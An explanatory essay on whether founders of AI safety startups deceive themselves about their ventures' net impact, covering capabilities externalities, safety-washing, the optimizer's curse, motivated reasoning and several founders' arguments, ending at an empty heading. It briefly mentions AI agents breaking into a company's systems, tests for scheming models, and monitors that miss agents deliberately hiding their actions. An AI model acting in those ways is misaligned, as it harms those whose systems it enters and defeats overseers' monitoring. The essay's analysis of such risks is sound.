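# Founder self-deception about the net impact of AI safety ventures

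## What net impact means and how founders can deceive themselves about it

An AI safety venture is a company or non-profit founded with the stated aim of reducing risks from advanced AI. These risks range from criminals using a model to plan an attack to AI systems escaping their operators' control. Some ventures do research or lobby governments, while others sell tools and tests to AI developers. For-profit ventures are often called "alignment startups", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Founders have to judge whether their venture will do more good than harm, but they are badly placed to do so because their income and reputation come to depend on the answer and they seldom find out when they are wrong. Whether they actually overrate their ventures is an open question.

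A founder is deciding whether to start a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. AI developers would pay her to examine models before release, for example to check whether they will help with a cyberattack or deceive their users. To find out whether the plan is useful, as it seems to be, she has to compare the world with her company to the world without it.

A venture's net impact is all the good it does minus all the harm, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose the founder's company would find twenty serious faults a year. If the developers' own staff or a rival firm would have found sixteen of them anyway, her company has added four. Suppose also that a clean report from her company lets a developer release a model two months sooner than it otherwise would have. The earlier release counts as a harm in her company's net impact.

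Net impact has a direction (good or bad) and a magnitude (how large). A founder who gets only the magnitude wrong may waste some years and some donors' money. If she thinks her impact is good when it is bad, she leaves the world worse off than if she had done nothing, and working harder increases the harm.

### How safety work can do harm

Work on AI safety could do more harm than good. Schmied (2026) listed ways this could happen in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, after finding no good list of them. He opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic. The remark comes from *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Karnofsky names several of the same ways.

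The best known is the capabilities externality, a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. Critics have long raised this concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique makes models better behaved but also much easier to sell. Schmied notes that people now have the same worry about tests of the kind our founder wants to run. A report on where a model fails shows the developer what to improve. Safety work can also have this effect through people, money and publicity. On Schmied's account, AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers.

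Safety-washing is work that makes an AI product or company look safer than it is, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a founder's tests might cover cyberattacks well and deception badly, but a customer might still tell the public that an independent firm had examined the model. Karnofsky points out that even successful research can persuade people that the problem is closer to solved than it is, so they turn to other things.

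*Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings about safety work that backfires, includes a sharper version of this worry from Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety. Dai separates the safety problems that company leaders and officials can understand from those that they find obscure. Leaders will probably hold a model back while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Once somebody solves it, they release the model, with the obscure problems still unsolved and less time left to work on them. Work on the easily understood problems would therefore have low or even negative value. This would include the testing company's work, since it sells tests for faults that a customer can see and understand. But the argument holds only if developers would wait and somebody would use the extra time to work on the obscure problems. If developers release on schedule regardless of the test results, finding and fixing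 the visible faults makes the model safer without bringing its release forward.

A venture also takes researchers away from other jobs. If a researcher would have done more good in the other job, the difference counts against the founder's company. Karnofsky describes the same thing happening with ideas, when people get excited about a project and try it instead of an approach that would have worked.

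Schmied regards work on AI governance as high-variance, because bad regulation can make matters worse and campaigning can turn AI into a partisan issue or raise the risk of conflict between great powers. A testing company can contribute to bad regulation even if it stays out of politics. A government that wants rules in a hurry will look for existing tests, and it may write the company's tests into law, including their gaps. Karnofsky thinks nearly anything that touches policy either concentrates power over AI or spreads it out. Fewer and more tightly regulated projects may lower the chance of losing control of an AI, but they raise the chance that a small group of people uses one to seize power.

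Schmied's remaining entries are more speculative. Measures to control AIs might make relations between humans and AIs hostile, or might wrong the AIs, if AIs turn out to matter morally. The field may also lose some of its honesty as it grows and professionalises. Schmied left out several worries he finds implausible, including that safety advocates will lose credibility if the disasters they predict don't happen.

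This list of possible harms shows that a founder cannot tell from her intentions whether her impact is positive or negative. It does not show that safety work does harm on balance, because it does not establish how much each harm matters. Schmied himself puts the chance that safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and says that he has not properly thought the figure through.

Karnofsky's often-quoted remark that the odds are "worse than 51/49" is easy to misread. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be about 60% confident that it helps, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky, who still recommends the field, meant that the odds were only just above 50%, not that safety work probably does harm. He was also talking about effects on the whole long-run future, over billions of years. Wiblin suggested that over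 twenty to fifty years the odds for some kinds of work are nearer 60/40, though by far the most likely outcome is that the work makes no difference. Karnofsky mostly agreed that a smaller scope makes such a figure more reasonable.

His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company and matters for how much weight to give his view. The view that nobody can be sure whether their net impact is positive or negative weakens the accusation that Anthropic does harm as well as the claim that it does good. His figure and Schmied's are each one person's informal judgement, and no one has measured this.

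### Why a founder gets so little correction

Like most businesses, the testing company would learn from its customers whether they value its tests enough to renew their contracts. But a developer might pay because the tests make its models safer, because a regulator expects a report, or because a report calms nervous buyers, and the payment wouldn't show the founder which. She needs to know how much she has changed the chance of a disaster that has not happened and perhaps never will, and nothing she can observe shows her that. She would learn little even from a disaster, because one could easily happen even if her company had cut the chance of it from 10% to 9%, which would have made the company well worth starting.

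Strong sales may even be a sign of low impact. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) explains why with a simple model. AI companies gain commercially from some safety work because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. They will therefore spend on it until another dollar spent on safety earns them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work that they want for commercial reasons would get done with or without any particular person or outside firm, so the counterfactual impact of whoever does it is roughly zero. On this model, a testing company's full order book is mostly evidence that someone else would have filled the orders.

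The model is deliberately crude. According to the same post, a founder who cares about preventing catastrophe may well do the job better than a contractor who only wants good scores. Some tests also address dangers that customers have little commercial reason to investigate.

The post adds a second mechanism, which is harder to accept. Visible accidents make companies and governments more careful. For instance, AI companies had much stronger reasons to spend on safety after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Work that prevents small accidents may therefore also prevent the alarm that would have led to stronger rules. The post gives a mixed assessment of tests for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend), because demonstrating a problem raises awareness, but catching it early may prevent a public incident that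 would have raised awareness more. On this view, such tests look mostly good once AIs are capable enough to take over if unrestrained. This reasoning counts accidents as useful and depends on governments responding to them sensibly.

Karnofsky is more optimistic about feedback. He says safety work used to be mostly theory and persuasion, but many projects now have clear goals, and people can tell whether they have reached them. That is true of the technical part, where the founder could plant faults in a model and count how many her tests catch. She would learn whether the tests work, but not whether customers release models sooner because of them.

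Advisers have the same difficulty. According to *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, judging whether career advice in this field does good would require unavailable data on how many people succeed in changing careers and how strong the candidates are.

### Four reasons for a high estimate

Suppose the founder announces that her company will make AI much safer, but the claim is too optimistic. She may know that the tests do little and be lying to investors.

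A founder who misjudges her venture's net impact may have made an honest mistake, which she would correct if someone showed it to her. For example, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), which tried to calculate the worth of a career in the field, left out the possibility that safety research does harm. When a reader pointed this out, the reply was "I hadn't thought of this". A published correction later said that the piece had also misreported the forecasting group Samotsvety's probability of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when the group's 2022 figure was 25%. This second error made the danger, and therefore the value of working on it, look smaller, so it probably didn't come from a wish to make safety careers look good.

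A high estimate can also come from selection, if the founder looked at many ideas and kept the one that scored best. Or it can come from self-deception, which means holding a false or overconfident belief because it serves one's interests, while sincerely believing it is well founded. Unlike a founder who is honestly mistaken, a self-deceived founder stays mistaken because of her interests.

Selection deserves a closer look before self-deception, because it produces overestimates in people who have no bias at all.

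### The optimizer's curse in numbers

When several options are compared using noisy estimates, the one that looks best is, on average, worse than it looks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the true value plus some error, so whoever picks the idea with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value was overestimated.

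Suppose a founder compares ten venture ideas, each with a true value of exactly 0, meaning it does neither good nor harm. Her estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them fall between −2 and +2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so her best idea will look on average like +3.1 (1.54 × 2), although its true value is 0. The chance that none of the ten looks better than zero is about one in a thousand. The overestimate grows with the number of ideas. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that the best of three worthless options looks good by 0.85 standard deviations on average and the best of thirty by about two, which for this founder would be +1.7 and +4.

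Ten equally worthless ideas are an extreme case. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen on merit. For three options, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper gives an average disappointment of 0.85 error standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a fault in the simulation, which a reader noticed.

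So let the ideas differ. Their true values now spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which means that half of them do some good and half do some harm. The founder's error still has a standard deviation of 2, and one idea comes out at +3. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average that estimate with a prior, meaning what she would have expected of such an idea before she studied it:

corrected estimate = α × raw estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

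Here α is 1 / (1 + 2²), or 0.2. With a prior of 0, the estimate of +3 shrinks to +0.6. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.89, so zero is about two thirds of a standard deviation below the corrected estimate, and the chance that the idea is harmful is about 25%. If she had taken her +3 at face value, with its error of 2, she would have put that chance at about 7%, even without shading any number in her own favour.

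The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps the raw estimate at +3 and the spread of true values at 1, and changes one other input at a time.

| Prior (value of a typical idea) | Standard deviation of her error | Corrected estimate | Chance that the idea is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +0.6 | 25% |
| +0.5 | 2 | +1.0 | 13% |
| −0.5 | 2 | +0.2 | 41% |
| 0 | 1 | +1.5 | 2% |

Much of the disagreement about safety ventures is about the first column. Someone who thinks the typical venture speeds up AI a little will still see close to even odds that this one's net impact is positive, despite the founder's promising study. The last row shows the value of better evidence, since the same +3 becomes quite reassuring when she halves her error.

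*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. If all her estimates are equally noisy, the idea that scored highest is still her best bet among the ten. But the overestimate can still affect whether she should start a venture at all. If an ordinary research job would be worth +1, a venture would be the better option at +3 but not at +0.6.

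When some estimates are noisier than others, even the ranking of projects goes wrong. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among fifteen well-evidenced projects and fifteen speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative projects were four times as large. An evaluator who took the estimates at face value picked a speculative project 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

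Safety ventures are among the more speculative. But their defenders can fairly reply that the true values may also vary widely, since a venture that helped prevent a catastrophe would be worth an enormous amount. In the formula, α depends on how widely the true values vary relative to the errors. If both vary equally, α is a half and the discount is much milder.

Nobody knows either spread for AI safety, because nobody observes the true values. titotal concedes that a correction built on guessed inputs could make an estimate worse. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for this reason, although it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on a single experiment. The cut from +3 to +0.6 should be read in the same spirit, as an illustration of how large the effect can be. (A related effect,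 the unilateralist's curse, works across people instead of ideas: when any one of many people can act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the action.)

### Signs of self-deception

Motivated reasoning, the usual route to self-deception, means judging evidence more leniently when it favours the conclusion one wants. Selection stops once the founder has chosen a venture, but motivated reasoning can continue for as long as the company exists. Once it is running, she has staff to pay and a public reputation as someone who makes AI safer, and both give her reasons to want to believe that the company's impact is good.

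Besides money, *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* points to two other motives: attachment to a theory or a group, and the wish to see oneself as farsighted or as brave enough to face doom. These can distort a critic's judgement as easily as a founder's.

Hard work may add to the problem. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, the post from which Schmied took his list, says that people who push themselves to the limit become more prone to motivated reasoning about their work and have less time to reflect on it, which is dangerous when they are unsure whether their impact is good or bad. Most founders are in this position in their first few years. The post offers no measurements, and finding out how common overconfidence is among founders in general takes surveys.

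One outward sign of self-deception is that a founder scrutinizes bad news about her impact more closely than good news. Suppose a developer fixes three faults after reading her report, and she puts the story on her website the same afternoon. A month later, another developer moves a release earlier and cites her clean report as the reason. This time she asks for the internal emails, doubts that the report made any difference, and suggests waiting for more data. Either response would be fine alone, but she questioned her report's influence only when the news was bad.

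Another sign of self-deception is that a founder's beliefs change to suit her interests. Before she had customers, she may have thought that tests paid for by developers were worthless. If she came to think they were adequate in the month she signed her first contract with a developer, and she saw no new evidence that month, the contract is the most likely reason.

A founder may also change her standard for success after a bad result. Suppose she says in January that her company will have been worth starting if at least one developer delays a release because of its findings. By December no developer has, and she says the point was always to build trust with them.

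All of these signs of self-deception can have innocent explanations, so outsiders can seldom prove it. A founder who has already answered many versions of an objection may reasonably spend less time on the next one. People's beliefs match their jobs partly because they look for work that fits what they already believe. And sometimes a founder drops a measure because she has learned that it was a poor one. To distinguish self-deception from these cases, an outsider would have to know what she believed before the result came in and how she would have treated equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Outsiders mostly have her public statements, many of them written to win over investors or donors.

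Self-deception is also hard to establish because it requires a false or overconfident belief, and nobody can check whether a belief about net impact is either. If a founder's company fails, or a model it approved does serious damage, her decision may still have been sound. Even an original estimate that was far too high doesn't show that she deceived herself, because a founder with no motive to do so, who carefully compared ten ideas and chose the one that looked best, would have announced much the same figure.

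## The arguments founders give for AI safety startups

Several founders of AI safety ventures have published arguments that companies, not just charities and universities, should work on making AI safer. They wrote when their ventures were new, before anyone could know the results. All stood to gain if readers agreed, and most said so.

### Four cases and their authors' interests

In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, argued that startups would bring in investors' money that charities cannot get and would train people who could later found or fund other projects. The same post invited engineers to apply for consulting work, most of it unrelated to alignment at the time, and invited wealthy investors to ask about deals in safety startups. One co-author disclosed in a footnote that he and his husband held stakes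 in OpenAI and other AI startups, and added that he would happily "set those investments on fire" if it meant being alive in a few decades.

Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which sells mainly to AI researchers, and took it through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (2025), he calls himself "a bit biased" after years of fascination with startups. He thinks AGI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is likely enough within five years that he should plan his life around it, but he admits he may believe this because he wants to be someone who believes it. Much of his case depends on that belief, since he expects the market for safety products to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

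Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). He published *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) alongside Apollo's announcement that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo had raised money from venture investors and was setting up a product team. Hobbhahn says he isn't fully confident in his thesis, and he warns that motivated reasoning is a danger for any founder in his position, including himself.

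The broadest claims come from BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* (2026). BlueDot runs AI safety courses and an "Incubator Week" for people who want to found companies. Lysander Mawby, who co-wrote the essay, went through the incubator, helped to run it and was building a safety company when he wrote. His co-author, Josh Landes, works for BlueDot and started the incubator with a colleague. The essay gives these facts in a closing note and leaves readers to decide what they imply.

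### Whether the added capabilities are negligible

AE Studio accepts that a safety startup can speed up AI, but argues that the effect would be "functionally negligible" because far more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment. A BlueDot author gave a similar answer to a critic, citing estimates that the world spends about 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety. That ratio depends on what counts as safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, counts research on the gravest risks from advanced AI but leaves out work on privacy, fairness and disinformation.

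In a simple numerical version of the argument, the world spends 1 unit on safety and 250 on capabilities. A new venture spends 0.01 units, and a tenth of that leaks into capabilities. Safety gains 0.009 units, a rise of 0.9%, while capabilities gain 0.001 units, a rise of 0.0004%. In proportion, the venture has helped safety 2,250 times as much as capabilities.

This is a good argument against one kind of worry. A founder probably doesn't need to worry that her company will rent some computing time, or occasionally fix a bug in a tool that AI developers also use.

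But almost any venture would pass the same calculation. Even if 99% of the venture's money went to making AI more powerful, safety would rise by 0.01% and capabilities by only 0.004%, so it would still count as a safety venture. The calculation measures a company's effect on capabilities by the money it spends on them, but some effects have little to do with money.

Suppose the leak is an insight that makes the whole industry 1% more productive. That is worth 2.5 units, or 250 times the venture's budget, and the 1% gain in capabilities outweighs the 0.9% gain in safety. If the venture has only a one in ten chance of producing such an insight, the expected gain in capabilities is 0.1%. The safety gain is then still larger, but by nine to one instead of 2,250 to one, and the result now depends on a probability the founder has to guess.

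A trained team can have the same kind of effect. If the founder of the testing company teaches twenty engineers how advanced models fail, and an AI developer later hires them all, her accounts will record only their salaries. AE Studio's list of possible harms consists mostly of similar effects: better algorithms, better research judgement, more demand for AI, and organisations that drift from alignment into capabilities. Counting the researchers who work elsewhere doesn't measure the size of any of these effects.

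In the comments under the post, one of its co-authors gave a different estimate, that voluntary restraint by people who care about safety slows capabilities by "at most 5%" while probably halving progress on safety. Five per cent of 250 units is 12.5, more than twelve times the world's total safety spending in the example. The figure is that high because the co-author assumed that people worried about AI tend to pick unusually important research directions, which gives them more influence than their numbers suggest. This argument is better than the one in the post because it admits that giving up restraint would speed up capabilities and explains why the trade is worthwhile. Both percentages are guesses, though, and the co-author acknowledges that the counterfactuals are hard to estimate.

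Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the past decade, and he considers this a very large downside of their work. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Another example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Some researchers joined the project because they expected that looking things up would make a model more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

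Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo's cases also come from large, well-funded laboratories. They are good evidence that safety work can leak a lot, but not of how often a small company's work does.

A reassuring product is harder to assess than an insight. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay was thinking of building safety monitors, which watch AI systems at work and raise an alarm when they misbehave. The reader asked whether such monitors might really be "things that make AI more reliable" for business, so that companies would use less AI if nobody built them. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make commercial AI more useful, but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people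 elsewhere work on full time. The reader answered that those people aren't all working on monitors, and that reliable products make it more profitable to develop the next model. Some people go further and object to any AI startup on the grounds that it attracts investment, an objection that also came up when Coordinal Research asked *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*

The reader also suggested asking whether the capabilities team at a company indifferent to safety would build the same product. If it would, the founder needs a better defence than the size of the industry.

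### What revenue measures

BlueDot calls revenue "a reality check". Sales show a founder that people want the product, while a lack of sales means they haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price or don't want it. Researchers can spend years on a tool that nobody uses, but a company with no customers learns sooner that nobody is using its product.

However, the founder learns about her customers. AE Studio advises founders to use customers' opinions as their feedback signal, but concedes in a footnote that this leaves them "grounded in your society's perception of reality" instead of in reality. It thinks this tradeoff is often worthwhile.

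The difference matters for the kind of product that Apollo Research now sells. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, which monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves) and lets users follow what all their agents are doing. A hypothetical monitor A might catch 95% of accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, but only 5% of the cases in which an agent deliberately hides what it is doing, while a competing monitor B catches 85% of accidents and 60% of deliberate concealment. A customer that sees hundreds of accidents a year and, as far as it can tell, no concealment will buy monitor A, even though monitor B does more about the danger its maker was founded to reduce.

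Hobbhahn takes this problem more seriously than the others do. He says his whole case depends on the market rewarding roughly the same work that would reduce extreme risks, and that if it doesn't, safety products are "an actively bad idea". He gives two reasons to think it sometimes does. He expects the first AI systems able to automate AI research to be larger versions of today's, so tools built now will still work on them. He also thinks some commercial problems resemble the dangerous ones. For instance, controls that stop a malicious employee from reaching sensitive files would also hinder an AI system trying to do the same.

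On this account, revenue is evidence that a product solves today's problem, but founders need separate evidence that the solution will carry over to more dangerous systems. Hobbhahn expects safety monitoring to carry over well, but says this has not yet been confirmed in practice. He also says people who think safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs should reject his argument.

Revenue can mislead even as a measure of demand in a young market. Petersson writes that the most serious problems lie in the future, which makes it very hard to know whether a company has made something people want. His company found its first important customer largely through introductions from the AI safety community. Such a sale is weak evidence of wider demand, because the buyer may already share the founder's view of the risks.

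BlueDot adds that companies have the advantage of failing visibly, while a research project can fail without anybody noticing. But the failure a founder is sure to notice is financial, and a company could run out of money while selling a tool that would have prevented a disaster, or grow rich on one that makes a disaster more likely. BlueDot also suggests that when a company's original mission was a poor one, mission drift (the gradual replacement of its aim by whatever customers or funders reward) is "often a feature rather than a bug". That can be true, but a founder who adopts it as a general rule makes her company's record impossible to criticise, because she can count keeping the mission as success and dropping it as learning from the market.

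### What would have happened anyway

The economic model in the previous section implies that if safety products can make money, somebody else may build them. BlueDot answers that markets leave large gaps unfilled for years. People could pay online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made online payments easy for programmers to set up, didn't arrive until 2010. Slack arrived in 2013, though online messaging had existed since the 1980s.

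These examples show that obvious opportunities can go unused for a long time. A counterfactual requires an estimate of how much longer they would have gone unused if the founders of Stripe or Slack had done something else, and the examples don't provide one. Both companies are also famous successes, and one could just as easily list products that several companies launched within months of each other.

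Hobbhahn makes a more careful version of the argument, placing safety products between things people would buy if they existed and things so necessary that somebody is bound to make them. He thinks they are closer to the first group, and that the market would take years to appear without deliberate effort. He also expects companies that care only about profit to build worse safety products, because most people who understand the risks work elsewhere and because such companies would react to disasters instead of preparing for them.

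The credit a founder can claim depends on how much sooner her product arrives than a rival's would have, and how much better it is. Suppose her monitor prevents forty serious incidents a year, and that without her a rival would have arrived six months later with a product that prevented thirty. She can claim twenty incidents for the first six months and ten a year after that. If the rival would have matched her product's quality within a year of launching, her credit stops growing at that point. BlueDot is right that six months could matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly, but this justifies much less credit than counting every incident her product ever stops.

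The quality difference also depends on the founder continuing to care about safety, and Hobbhahn's own essay lists several ways a company like his could stop caring about it. If the founder's venture does harm, a large counterfactual effect makes things worse, because nobody else would have done that harm.

Ngo describes how this reasoning went wrong for a whole group. Researchers at the leading laboratories justified advancing AI by saying that others would do it if they didn't, but many of those others were also worried about safety and were using the same justification. He therefore recommends that people choose as though they were deciding for many others in a similar position. A founder who follows this advice would ask what happens if every safety-minded founder with a similar plan goes ahead.

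### Scale and direction

Petersson sums up his view as "Impact = Magnitude * Direction". He says most people give too little thought to how much good their career could do, while a smaller group worries so much about direction that it gives up on magnitude. Growing fast means hiring people who care less about the mission and giving votes to investors who want profit, so careful people stay small and do something they can be sure is good. He calls this "the easy way out" and suspects that it mostly protects their peace of mind.

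The formula is more useful when it includes a probability. If a venture of size 1 does either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, and the chance of good is 60%, its expected impact is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. The table shows what happens if the founder makes the venture ten times as large and, in doing so, becomes less sure that it does good.

| Size of venture | Chance that its impact is good | Expected impact |
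|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.2 |
| 10 | 55% | +1.0 |
| 10 | 52% | +0.4 |
| 10 | 51% | +0.2 |
| 10 | 48% | −0.4 |

Petersson's advice works well in the upper rows, where a founder can lose considerable certainty and still do five times as much expected good by growing. But as the probability of doing good falls from 52% to 48%, the larger venture goes from twice as good as the small one to clearly harmful, and nobody can estimate that probability for a safety venture to within four percentage points. Growth is a good bet for a founder whose confidence would stay well above 50% after new investors and staff join, but a poor one for a founder who started near even odds.

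Petersson thinks the people who did the most good aimed for size, but he calls this an "uninformed intuition" and asks readers for examples on either side. Examples would not settle much, because the people who did the most good and those who did the most harm must all have worked on a large scale.

AE Studio applies the reasoning of venture capital, that most startups will fail but the few that succeed will matter enormously. An investor can think this way because she spreads her money over many companies and can lose no more than she puts in. One commenter warned that founders often copy their investors' appetite for risk without having their investors' diversification. Harm to the world also has no such limit, because a safety company that helps cause an accident can do other people damage far greater than the amount invested in it.

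### Companies against charities

Critics of safety startups mostly object to their incentives. A charity has to please its funders, but they usually want to improve the world, so at worst they push it towards their own idea of how to do that. A company has to please customers who want their immediate problems solved, so it may get very good at building things that sell while learning nothing about whether they make AI safer.

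Defenders reply that charities get even less feedback. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* (2025) points out that few people complain about a bad service that cost them nothing, and that charities lack a "natural kill function", meaning nothing forces a useless one to close. BlueDot adds that researchers have distorting incentives too, such as needing to publish at well-known conferences and keep grant-makers happy. This fairly answers anyone who thinks charities are free of bias. But a critic can agree that charities are less efficient and still prefer them, because a useless charity mostly wastes money and time, while a successful company with the wrong product may increase the danger.

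Companies can also raise much more money than charities. BlueDot puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and notes that one startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about what some of the largest safety grant-makers give away in a year. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend between $10 million and $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He would still leave theoretical research and most work on AI governance to charities, because this work has no obvious customers and looking for some would distract from it.

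Founders sometimes choose a for-profit structure for practical reasons. Luthien, a safety non-profit, announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation partly because its accelerator, Seldon Lab, required it to be for-profit. It also said that grants arrive too slowly for the market it wants to influence. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is evidence that the company will do more good than the non-profit would have.

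The more serious charge is that safety companies drift from their original purpose. One critic wrote in reply to BlueDot that they "almost inevitably" end up making things worse. Anthropic is the usual example. A BlueDot author answered that there are too few cases to establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The first point is correct, but there are also too few cases to show that safety companies can be trusted to keep to their purpose.

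AI safety startups lack a track record, but Hobbhahn describes how one could drift away from safety work, which he calls "getting pulled sideways". A company that sells safety tests to AI developers might find that they will pay more for capability tests, or for environments that train models in new skills. A company that makes safety monitors might find that the same software can measure how capable an agent is, and move its staff to that work. The founder might argue that the extra income will pay for more safety research, or that building other monitors will teach the team how to make better safety monitors. Hobbhahn thinks either could be true, which makes such justifications hard to tell from rationalisation.

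Apollo Research has tried to guard against this by reserving two seats on its future six-seat board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. When Apollo announced this, the board had three seats, one of them reserved. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo. A single director can ask awkward questions and object in public, but cannot outvote the other two.

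### Suspicious convergence

In all four cases, the author concludes that something they wanted to do anyway is also very good for the world. Gregory Lewis named this pattern in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. She has good reason to be suspicious, because the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another.

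The best option for one purpose is often not the best for another, even when the two purposes go together. Fast runners tend to be good throwers, but the fastest runner in a large group is rarely the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of others, and one of the many people who run nearly as fast as the winner is likely to throw better.

Suppose a founder has ten possible plans, and that profit and benefit to the world are normally distributed across such plans with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the most profitable of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in profit but only 0.77 above it in benefit, while the most beneficial will be 1.54 above the mean in benefit. So if she chooses for profit, she can expect a plan that is better than average for the world, but only half as far above average as the best one available. If the correlation were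 0.9, she would lose very little, and if it were zero, she couldn't use profit to predict benefit.

It is therefore plausible that a profitable plan is also useful, but much less plausible that the most profitable plan is also the most useful. Lewis makes the same distinction between weak and strong claims, and adds that convergence is less surprising when there are few options or when the two measures are closely linked. Hobbhahn's argument is mostly of the weak kind, since he says only that profit and usefulness coincide in some fields and names others where they don't. Petersson makes a stronger claim in his advice to people considering a job at a large AI company: "Startups are more fun, and you will have much more counterfactual impact." Startups may offer both, but the claim about impact needs separate evidence.

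Lewis also describes two signs of bias. One is that a person accepts an important new idea but changes nothing, finding new reasons for what he was already doing. The other is the order in which people came to their beliefs. If people who loved opera first are much more likely to think it best for human welfare than people who thought about welfare first, enthusiasm for opera is probably influencing their judgment. By this test, AE Studio's case deserves more suspicion than Apollo's. AE Studio was already a consultancy when it recommended consulting as a way to prepare for founding a safety company. Apollo began under a charitable sponsor and said in 2023 that it might become a company. It also points to a change in the evidence from late 2024, when researchers began to see early versions of the failures that theorists had predicted, which gave customers a reason to pay for protection. Some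 suspicion remains because Apollo still gained from its conclusion.

None of this shows that any of the founders is wrong. Lewis stresses that a biased person can still be right, and he admits that he has made suspicious arguments for global poverty charities. His advice is to discount what someone with a stake says, but keep listening and look at the reasons. Once a founder finds that her profitable plan does some good, the most useful next step is to compare it with the alternatives. She needs to ask which plan she would choose if none of them made money, and how much good she gives up if she chooses a different one.

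### Founders who are too cautious

A founder can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a venture that would have done good. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written by a leader of the research training programme MATS, argues that this happens often in the field. The author admits an obvious conflict of interest and describes the post as "hot takes" with less support than it should have. It argues that the people most alarmed by AI tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, so they are unlikely to start organisations, and that grant-makers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year from would-be researchers and 2.2-fold from mentors, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold.

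Those figures show that more people want to enter the field than it absorbs, but not that new organisations would put them to good use. There is good reason to think, however, that warnings about harm can backfire. Suppose fifty careful founders have ventures with a 70% chance of doing good, and fifty careless ones have ventures with a 50% chance. If each venture does one unit of good or harm, the careful group adds a net 20 units of good on average and the careless group adds none. A general warning will mostly discourage the careful founders, because the careless ones won't take it seriously. If all the careful founders quit, the 20 units are lost and the careless group's harmful ventures still go ahead.

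A critic of the MATS post thinks it is too optimistic. The critic wrote that encouraging young people to start a safety organisation will by default produce somebody who sells training environments to the big AI developers, which probably makes things worse. The MATS author replied that they knew of only two such startups from the safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

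The count of 150 does not settle the argument either, because the two disagree about whether those organisations promote safety. None of the four founders' cases cites a study that compares what safety founders predicted about their impact with what happened afterwards. The critic proposed something close to such a study, a bet on how well a list of new safety organisations will have turned out in five years, judged by a small panel that both sides trust.

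## How entrepreneurs judge their odds, and how pitching changes their beliefs

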